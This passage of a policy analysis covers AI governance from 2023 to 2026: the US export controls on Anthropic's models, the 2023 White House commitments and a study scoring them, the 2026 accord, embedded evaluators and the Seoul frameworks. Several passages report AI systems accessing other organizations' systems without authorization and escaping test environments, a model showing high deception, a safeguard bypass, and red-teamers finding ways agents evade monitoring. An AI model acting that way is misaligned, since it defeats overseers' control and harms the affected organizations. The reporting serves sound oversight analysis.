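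The other reading is that officials gave up the word "safety" to save the work. By early 2025 the word had become associated in Washington with censorship and the Biden administration, and the US institute could easily have disappeared. But governments of any party will pay to learn whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The chemistry project and the growing number of agreements with companies fit this explanation, as does Britain's 2026 budget, which put another £500 million into a package that included frontier AI testing and cyber defenses. However, nobody can know what would have happened under the old name, and the explanation does not account for the work on discrimination, which no one protected. It is most convincing for Britain, where the institute kept its staff and its wider research.

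Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, dispute the assumption in both readings that the "safety" of 2023 was a sound standard. *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from risk thresholds, the level of risk that a society is willing to bear. Regulators of nuclear power and other safety-critical systems spent decades developing such thresholds and methods for proving that a system meets them. Governments have agreed on no thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and organizations devoted to "AI safety" filled the gap, replacing established engineering terms with vaguer ones such as "alignment" and using speculative catastrophes and a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk for the sake of speed. On this account, the companies had co-opted the safety label before any government dropped it, and as a result armed forces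 may adopt models that would fail the tests applied to other military equipment.

The argument identifies a weakness in the institutes' method. A test that finds a model gives little help to weapon builders doesn't measure whether the model is reliable enough to pick targets or run a hospital ward. But the traditional methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models. An engineer can calculate the failure rate of a reactor valve because the valve has one function, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses that nobody specified in advance. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military and critical systems, whose uses can be specified, so their case is strongest for the systems that the Bletchley text did least to address. Their prediction of ever weaker thresholds fits 2026 less well. That summer the US government applied a cybersecurity standard so strict, by Anthropic's account,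 that no frontier developer could have met it.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the main difference between the two versions is the length of government access, which fell from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30 in the signed order. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

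The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework" with developers. A company could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". Compared with Bletchley, the order is more specific about timing and names a decision-maker, but it covers a much narrower range of risks. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

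Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only that section, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. Most readers would still have taken the clause as a promise that companies could release models without permission.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those authorities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter, signed by Lutnick, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Fable is closely related to Mythos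 but has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching off both models for all customers.

The US government had a chance to object before Fable's launch. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Anthropic said that the government, the British institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, later reported a way around the safeguards, and the order followed (Gold, 2026). The pre-release tests that the Bletchley participants had wanted took place, but they did not trigger the restriction, and the institutes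 that ran them did not impose it.

### On what authority, and by what standard

The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. A ban covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

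The legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted nearly everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. The letter also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But a person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code, and the department had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of Fable's answers. The essay counters that the same rules do not treat handing over finished software as such a release, even though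 an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Legion, a legal technology company, sued on June 23.

The government published no standard. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. The company maintained that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to SecurityBrief, Anthropic's review found that the method had in one case produced code to exploit a flaw, and that every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the claim was specific enough for the government to refute, and it published no refutation. Anthropic accepted that the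 state should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

Commerce first let selected organizations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls entirely on June 30, after Anthropic had revised its safeguards with help from the government and Amazon. Lutnick's letter listed what Anthropic had promised in return. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), this included working with the government "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". An emergency measure about two products thus led to a continuing commitment that also covered future ones. The commitment was formally voluntary, but Anthropic made it while the government was keeping its best models off the market.

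In late June the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and this time the government didn't need a letter. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI could guess what might follow if it refused. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim cites a memo in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office reportedly made the decision, for the same cybersecurity reasons. Altman said publicly that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Hashim calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and welcomes it on balance, because he prefers a government that acts without proper standards to one that doesn't act.

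Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that they still had not released it in September. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials discussed it. The public does not know the threshold or who the trusted partners are. A small developer therefore cannot tell without asking whether its next model is covered, and it may suspect that its largest competitors helped write the rules.

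Some members of Congress want to codify the arrangement, turning a voluntary standard into binding law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. The review would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, restoring part of the scope that the June order left out.

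### Who may test an American model

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's report, quotes a senior official explaining that they are "American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organizations, but it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

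The wording of the Bletchley agreement does not support calling this a breach. The governments had taken responsibility for models developed in their own countries, which is an argument for American testers going first. They planned to share results, while the request, as reported, concerned models. It does conflict with the practice that had developed since 2024, in which British specialists routinely tested American models because the companies let them. That practice had become the most impressive part of the agreement's implementation, but the text did not protect it. Britain had been the main proponent of government testing, but the American government could decide how much of it Britain could do.

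### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister since July, tried to reopen the international part of the agreement on November 30, 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. He also cited the security institute's view, held with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow anyone's capacity to oversee them. Britain will lead the G20 group of the world's largest economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact".

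Burnham proposed four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is also offering its expertise to companies and other countries.

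The third guardrail repeats the Bletchley idea of external tests, and the first is more ambitious than anything the participants accepted in 2023. China, India and Brazil belong to the G20 but took no part in the testing agreement, so the compact could reach much further, but it would need American consent. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the proposal alongside a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. At the United Nations that month, Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

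Burnham's principle leaves much to whoever carries it out. A company could say that humans retain control as long as an engineer can shut a system down. Burnham has spoken of human control "at every level" of AI development, which might require people to direct the research that companies increasingly hand to their own models. The proposal does not yet specify who would choose between these readings, or who could stop a developer that chose the easier one. The British government hopes leaders will sign the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act.

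## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at President Joe Biden's White House. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a much shorter accord with President Donald Trump. Both times the companies promised to check their own models with some help from outsiders, but kept the power to decide how much checking was enough.

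### The eight commitments

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, in which they promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, with both internal and external testers;
2. share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
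3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritize research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer and climate change.

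Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledge "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

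The government described the pledge in stronger terms than the companies had accepted. The White House's fact sheet for the July event, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the companies would have their AI systems tested internally and externally "before their release", in part by independent experts. In the full text, the companies promised to develop a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The red-teaming commitment does not include the word "before". It also leaves out minor releases, models a company uses only internally, and models outside the scope clause.

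On the first day, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) also pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, and Trump revoked it after returning to office, but nobody withdrew the pledge.

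### Which models count

The scope clause shaped the companies' promises more than any other sentence. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", for example models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and any other model then released. This excluded every model that the seven companies had on the market when they signed. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls the explicit focus on frontier models notable. The clause limits five of the eight commitments: those on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks and public reports.

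The pledge's scope then depends on whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each launch. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level. Models kept improving, so after a few years even small, cheap ones would exceed it, and the companies would have to red-team and publicly report on nearly every major launch. If it refers to the day of launch, the threshold rises with every advance by any competitor, and a company that always released the second-best model would never have to red-team anything under the pledge. The list of named models favors the fixed threshold, but the drafters introduced the list with "e.g.", so the models are only examples.

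The word "overall" causes a different problem. A model might write mediocre essays and poor code but be better than any other at designing viruses. It would not be more powerful overall, so a company could leave it untested without breaking the commitment, even though biological weapons come first on the list of risks the testers are supposed to examine. The companies named no benchmark for overall power and no person to decide borderline cases, which left each company to interpret the clause for itself.

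The White House rewrote the clause for the September signatories. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the bar at the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment". Under the July wording with a moving bar, a developer whose best model was well below GPT-4 would have promised almost nothing about its models, whereas the September wording covered its next flagship model. However, if the company with the world's strongest model released one slightly weaker than its own best, the new clause would not cover it, even if it were stronger than every rival's model.

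Other edits in the September text gave companies more leeway. Companies would now red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company writes many of its own contracts, so it could create some of the obligations that excuse it. Testers had to give significant attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The new introduction added that how companies prioritize and manage risks depends on what each system can do. These qualifications are sensible for a firm that makes a narrow image tool, but they also require the company to judge which risks are relevant before testing starts.

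Between July and September 2023, the pledge therefore expanded to cover a broader range of models, but with looser requirements for them. The eight headline promises hardly changed, so a reader who saw only those would have missed both changes.

### What researchers found when they scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive comparison of the pledge with what companies did. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. For example, the red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether a company red-teams internally, whether it uses external testers, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. With 16 signatories, this produced 480 scores.

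The researchers looked only at material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and safety policies. They searched by hand and used a language model to find documents they had missed. Two of them scored every item independently and had to justify each score with a source and a quotation. They avoided the problem of scope by looking at each company's flagship model, whether or not it would have met the July 2023 threshold.

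The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and content provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
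| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks for having nothing to watermark. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

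The lowest score, for security of model weights, is uncertain for a different reason. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 percent rather than 23. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues list in the text among eleven companies with a score of zero but show with 100 percent in their detailed results. Weight security ranks last with either average. Some of the zeros may also be weak evidence of how companies behaved, since Wang and colleagues concede that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that trains few models of its own.

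Red-teaming falls in the middle of the table, but it was the first commitment and the one the White House emphasized. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of tests covering all the listed risks. They were also the only companies that met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent. The September group signed only two months later, and all the companies had more than 15 months to publish something, so the late start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge already fitted the first group's business better. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Those six are all the July signatories except Inflection,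 so the two findings are nearly the same. Inflection scored 37 percent, below the September average. Signing early therefore appears to matter less than being a large developer with a safety staff and a habit of publishing technical reports.

### The limits of public evidence

The companies did not promise to publish proof of what they were doing, except in the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A zero in the study can therefore mean that a company ignored a commitment or that it fulfilled the commitment without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description of how a company watches for disloyal employees would help a disloyal employee avoid detection. But at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so companies can disclose something about their security without compromising it.

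Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. A published policy earns a point whether or not staff follow it, and the scorers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score is also not evidence that the pledge changed a company's behavior, since OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial and reputational reasons to red-team their models without it.

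The two researchers who did the scoring gave the same initial score in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76 percent, and they considered ambiguous wording a core reason for their disagreements in the rest. They disagreed this often even though they had the same documents and no stake in the outcome. Meta, which did have a stake, said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues required a company to share something beyond what it told everyone. In Stimmer's terms, this is norm recognition, because both sides accept that the commitment applies but differ on what it requires.

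Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges specify what counts as sufficient evidence, give different duties to different kinds of company, and require a public report, for example after six months, on what each company had done. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to the steps it has taken, but did not endorse Anthropic's view of its own record. The companies and the White House adopted none of these recommendations in the 2026 accord.

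### The accord of September 2026

That summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The models had reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in testing. Sanger (2026) observed that companies had discovered nearly all such cases after the fact. Days before the accord, OpenAI dropped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had shown high levels of deception. Trump was meanwhile calling the stories about misbehaving agents a "HOAX".

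On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. All of their companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign. Their companies had also joined the 2023 pledge.

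The text fits on one page and has only about 300 words. It describes four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls;
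- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, criticized the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official argued that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a binding agreement because nobody can show that such a sentence was false. The signatories used "will" for their promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

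This criticism is right about the main clause but omits a sentence near the end. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes that sentence, in which the companies promise that, whether or not the law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that never hired an outside auditor would break this promise. But the promise is weak because the companies set no date, so one that has not hired an auditor can always say it will do so soon.

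People began to read more into the text almost at once. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also said that the companies would be "policing each other", though under the four layers each company polices itself and pays attention to its rivals only at the regular meetings. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a news agency report, said that the accord "mandates" the four layers. Sanger, in an otherwise skeptical article, wrote that the companies had promised to let outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something went wrong. The clause on auditors contains neither promise, and a company could comply with it by hiring a consulting firm for a short review once a year.

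### What changed between the two texts

The signatories did not say whether the accord replaced the 2023 pledge, which under its own terms should have continued. Both texts therefore apply to five of the six companies.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the industry frontier (July) or the company's own best (September) | "Frontier models", without a definition |
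| When the duty applies | Mainly at major public releases | During training and deployment |
| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, use of tools, self-replication, bias and discrimination | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways |
| Outside checks | Red-teaming that draws on independent experts | An auditor or evaluator that assesses the company's controls |
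| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model in scope | None |
| Security of model weights | A separate commitment | None |
| Watermarks, societal research, social benefits | Three separate commitments | None |

The 2026 text is stricter in some respects. The 2023 red-teaming regime applied only to public releases, but the 2026 signatories extended the controls to training, after that summer's incidents had shown that a model can do damage long before its release. They also accepted that someone should check the controls, and they gave directors a part in this. A safety team that finds a problem the chief executive would rather ignore can now take it to the board committee, provided the company has set one up and its members are really independent.

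The 2026 pledges are also clearly narrower than those of 2023. They omit bias and discrimination, which were also dropped from the written mandate of the British institute. They also omit watermarks and the protection of model weights, the commitment on which companies had the worst record. The signatories introduced their list of risks with "areas like", so companies may monitor other risks but have not promised to.

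The loss of public reporting is probably the most important change. In 2023 the companies committed to publishing safety evaluation results for their most important models. Under the accord, the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee all report within the company. The signatories said the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any of the reports. To score the accord with their method, Wang and colleagues would have to rely entirely on what the companies chose to reveal.

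### "An independent external auditor or evaluator"

Auditors and evaluators do different jobs. An auditor compares what a company does with what it said it would do. An evaluator tests the model and reports what the model can do. The signatories treated the two as interchangeable and asked both to determine whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is a question for an auditor. If a company intends to review one in a thousand of its agents' actions, and does so, its monitoring is operating as intended, even if it misses nearly everything. An outside expert who called the plan itself too weak would be going beyond the clause.

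National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* nevertheless considers independent auditing the most interesting part of the text. Banks and public companies have long used outside audits so that managers are not the only judges of whether their own controls work. In those industries, however, laws and professional bodies help determine who may call themselves an auditor and what auditors must check. The accord neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. A company "partners" with its auditor, which suggests that it picks one and negotiates the terms, and the signatories did not specify who pays. The company can therefore choose a lenient firm, and a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

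Two of the six signatories soon announced more demanding arrangements. On October 15, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff so they could work inside the company as embedded evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

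OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies picked their own evaluators, which is the main difference from Anthropic's comparison to bank examiners, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR, although doing so after a critical report would look terrible. Anthropic has given more access to a single organization, while OpenAI has spread the work over four. With four assessors, a mistake or conflict of interest at one matters less, but an assessor with an agreed scope may not be able to pursue a problem outside it. Both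 companies need the right to redact published reports because some findings would help thieves or hackers. How much they can remove depends on what counts as narrow or confidential, and each company makes the initial judgment. A delay can matter more than a redaction if the report covers a model the company is about to release.

METR works in both companies, which gives it a rare chance to compare them. It also means much of the independent scrutiny of American frontier AI depends on one nonprofit's judgment and staff.

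An earlier exercise gives some idea of what such access can achieve. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as it stood in July. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

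This work is close to what the accord's third layer describes, and it went further than a minimal audit would have. Besides checking whether the monitoring worked as designed, the researchers reported that a whole stage of training had been left out. The public could also read about it. But the work examined OpenAI's system as it was two months before the accord, so it can't count as a result of the accord.

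### Whether the accord was worth signing

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Supporters value its flexibility. National Law Review notes that a rule prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't. A company under the accord can replace a monitoring method as soon as it stops working. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the realistic alternative to the accord was waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry.

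A voluntary promise may also have some legal force once a company has made it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive their customers. It would have a plausible case against a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls. A case based on the accord itself would be much harder, because "We believe each company should" is a statement of opinion, and without a deadline it is hard to prove that anyone was misled. Companies' later, more specific statements about who their evaluators are and what those evaluators can see would be better evidence, because they could be shown to be false. The accord could therefore gain some legal weight indirectly, by prompting companies to make such statements. But the agency would have to choose to bring the case, and the president who signed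 the accord also appoints the agency's leaders.

The former foreign investment official judged the accord by the standard for binding security agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does not meet that standard. National Law Review notes that it lacks, among other things, penalties, a supervising agency and a certification process. The official added that the text does not change the commercial reasons for pushing ahead with more capable models, and that the 2023 commitments had at least been more detailed. Sanger compared AI with medicines and aircraft, whose makers cannot approve their own products. He also thought the early-warning systems of the past few years had clearly failed, by the companies' own account.

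Sanger's most damaging observation is that many of the executives at the lunch were already taking the steps they promised. If so, the accord required little or nothing new from the most careful companies. It could still have been useful at less careful signatories, where employees and investors could cite a written minimum. But that benefit depends on who signed, and Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest developers of 2023, did not sign.

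Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that this was why Biden followed it with an executive order. OpenAI, which signed both the 2023 and 2026 pledges, takes a similar view. Its *AI policy window* says that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and calls for mandatory national regulation with common requirements for testing and independent assessment.

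### The first two months

By early December 2026, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI were the clearest sign that anyone was carrying out the accord, but it is doubtful that the accord did much to bring them about. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR only 16 days after the signing. Giving six outsiders broad access to a secretive company takes longer than that to negotiate, and Amodei had already proposed embedded experts in an essay published before the White House lunch. OpenAI had six weeks, so the accord could more plausibly have prompted its arrangement, but by then it also had Anthropic's example to match. The accord may have made such agreements easier to justify to a board or to investors, but it can't have supplied the details, because both companies went well beyond its wording.

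The government's own role remained unclear. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in October. The companies' promises about audits were public, but the White House would not reveal the contents of its own testing framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

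The signatories had also written that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would answer most of the objections to the accord, since a law could set a date, define an independent auditor and attach a penalty. The bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November deals with testing by the government. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

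## The Seoul commitments, company safety frameworks and the laws that followed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The White House pledge of 2023 had committed many of the same companies to test their models, but not to act on bad results. The Seoul commitments required companies to hold back a model that was too risky, but left each company to write the policy that determined when this requirement applied. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of those policies into legal duties.

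### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework would set thresholds at which such risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds.

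The phrase "would be deemed" does not specify who decides, but a neighboring sentence lets companies continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Companies should set the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A government can therefore advise, but the company sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

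Two clauses give the companies more discretion. The first says their approaches "may evolve in the future" as the science changes, in which case they will publish the changes and their reasons. This lets a company raise a threshold as well as lower one, without anyone's consent. The second commits the companies to being open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society, and each company decides when its own information meets that test.

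Governments meant to supply some of the missing content. On the summit's last day, according to a UK government press release, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. They had agreed on none by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so the companies set their own. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

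### Who published a framework

The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their safety frameworks. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the pledge mostly described what they were already doing. All three had frameworks when they signed, though Google DeepMind had introduced its own only four days earlier. OpenAI's progress report for Paris, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), pointed to the framework the company had issued in December 2023.

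Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the summit. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft, which covered future models it had not begun to develop. The company promised a final version within three months and took about six. In 2025 the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including ten of the sixteen that had signed in Seoul.

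Two of the original signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had none either. Missing the deadline had no formal consequence. The British government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on February 7, 2025, when it added names to the list of signatories.

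### How three companies filled in the blanks

The table compares the versions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that count | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
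| Who sets the threshold | The company; an internal advisory group approves the underlying threat models | The company | The company |
| What triggers action | "High" ability calls for safeguards before release; "Critical" ability calls for safeguards during development too | An early-warning test leads to a response plan; reaching a "critical capability level" calls for a safety review before release | "High" risk blocks release; "critical" risk stops development |
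| Who has the last word | Company leadership, with a board committee overseeing it | Internal governance bodies | Senior leadership |

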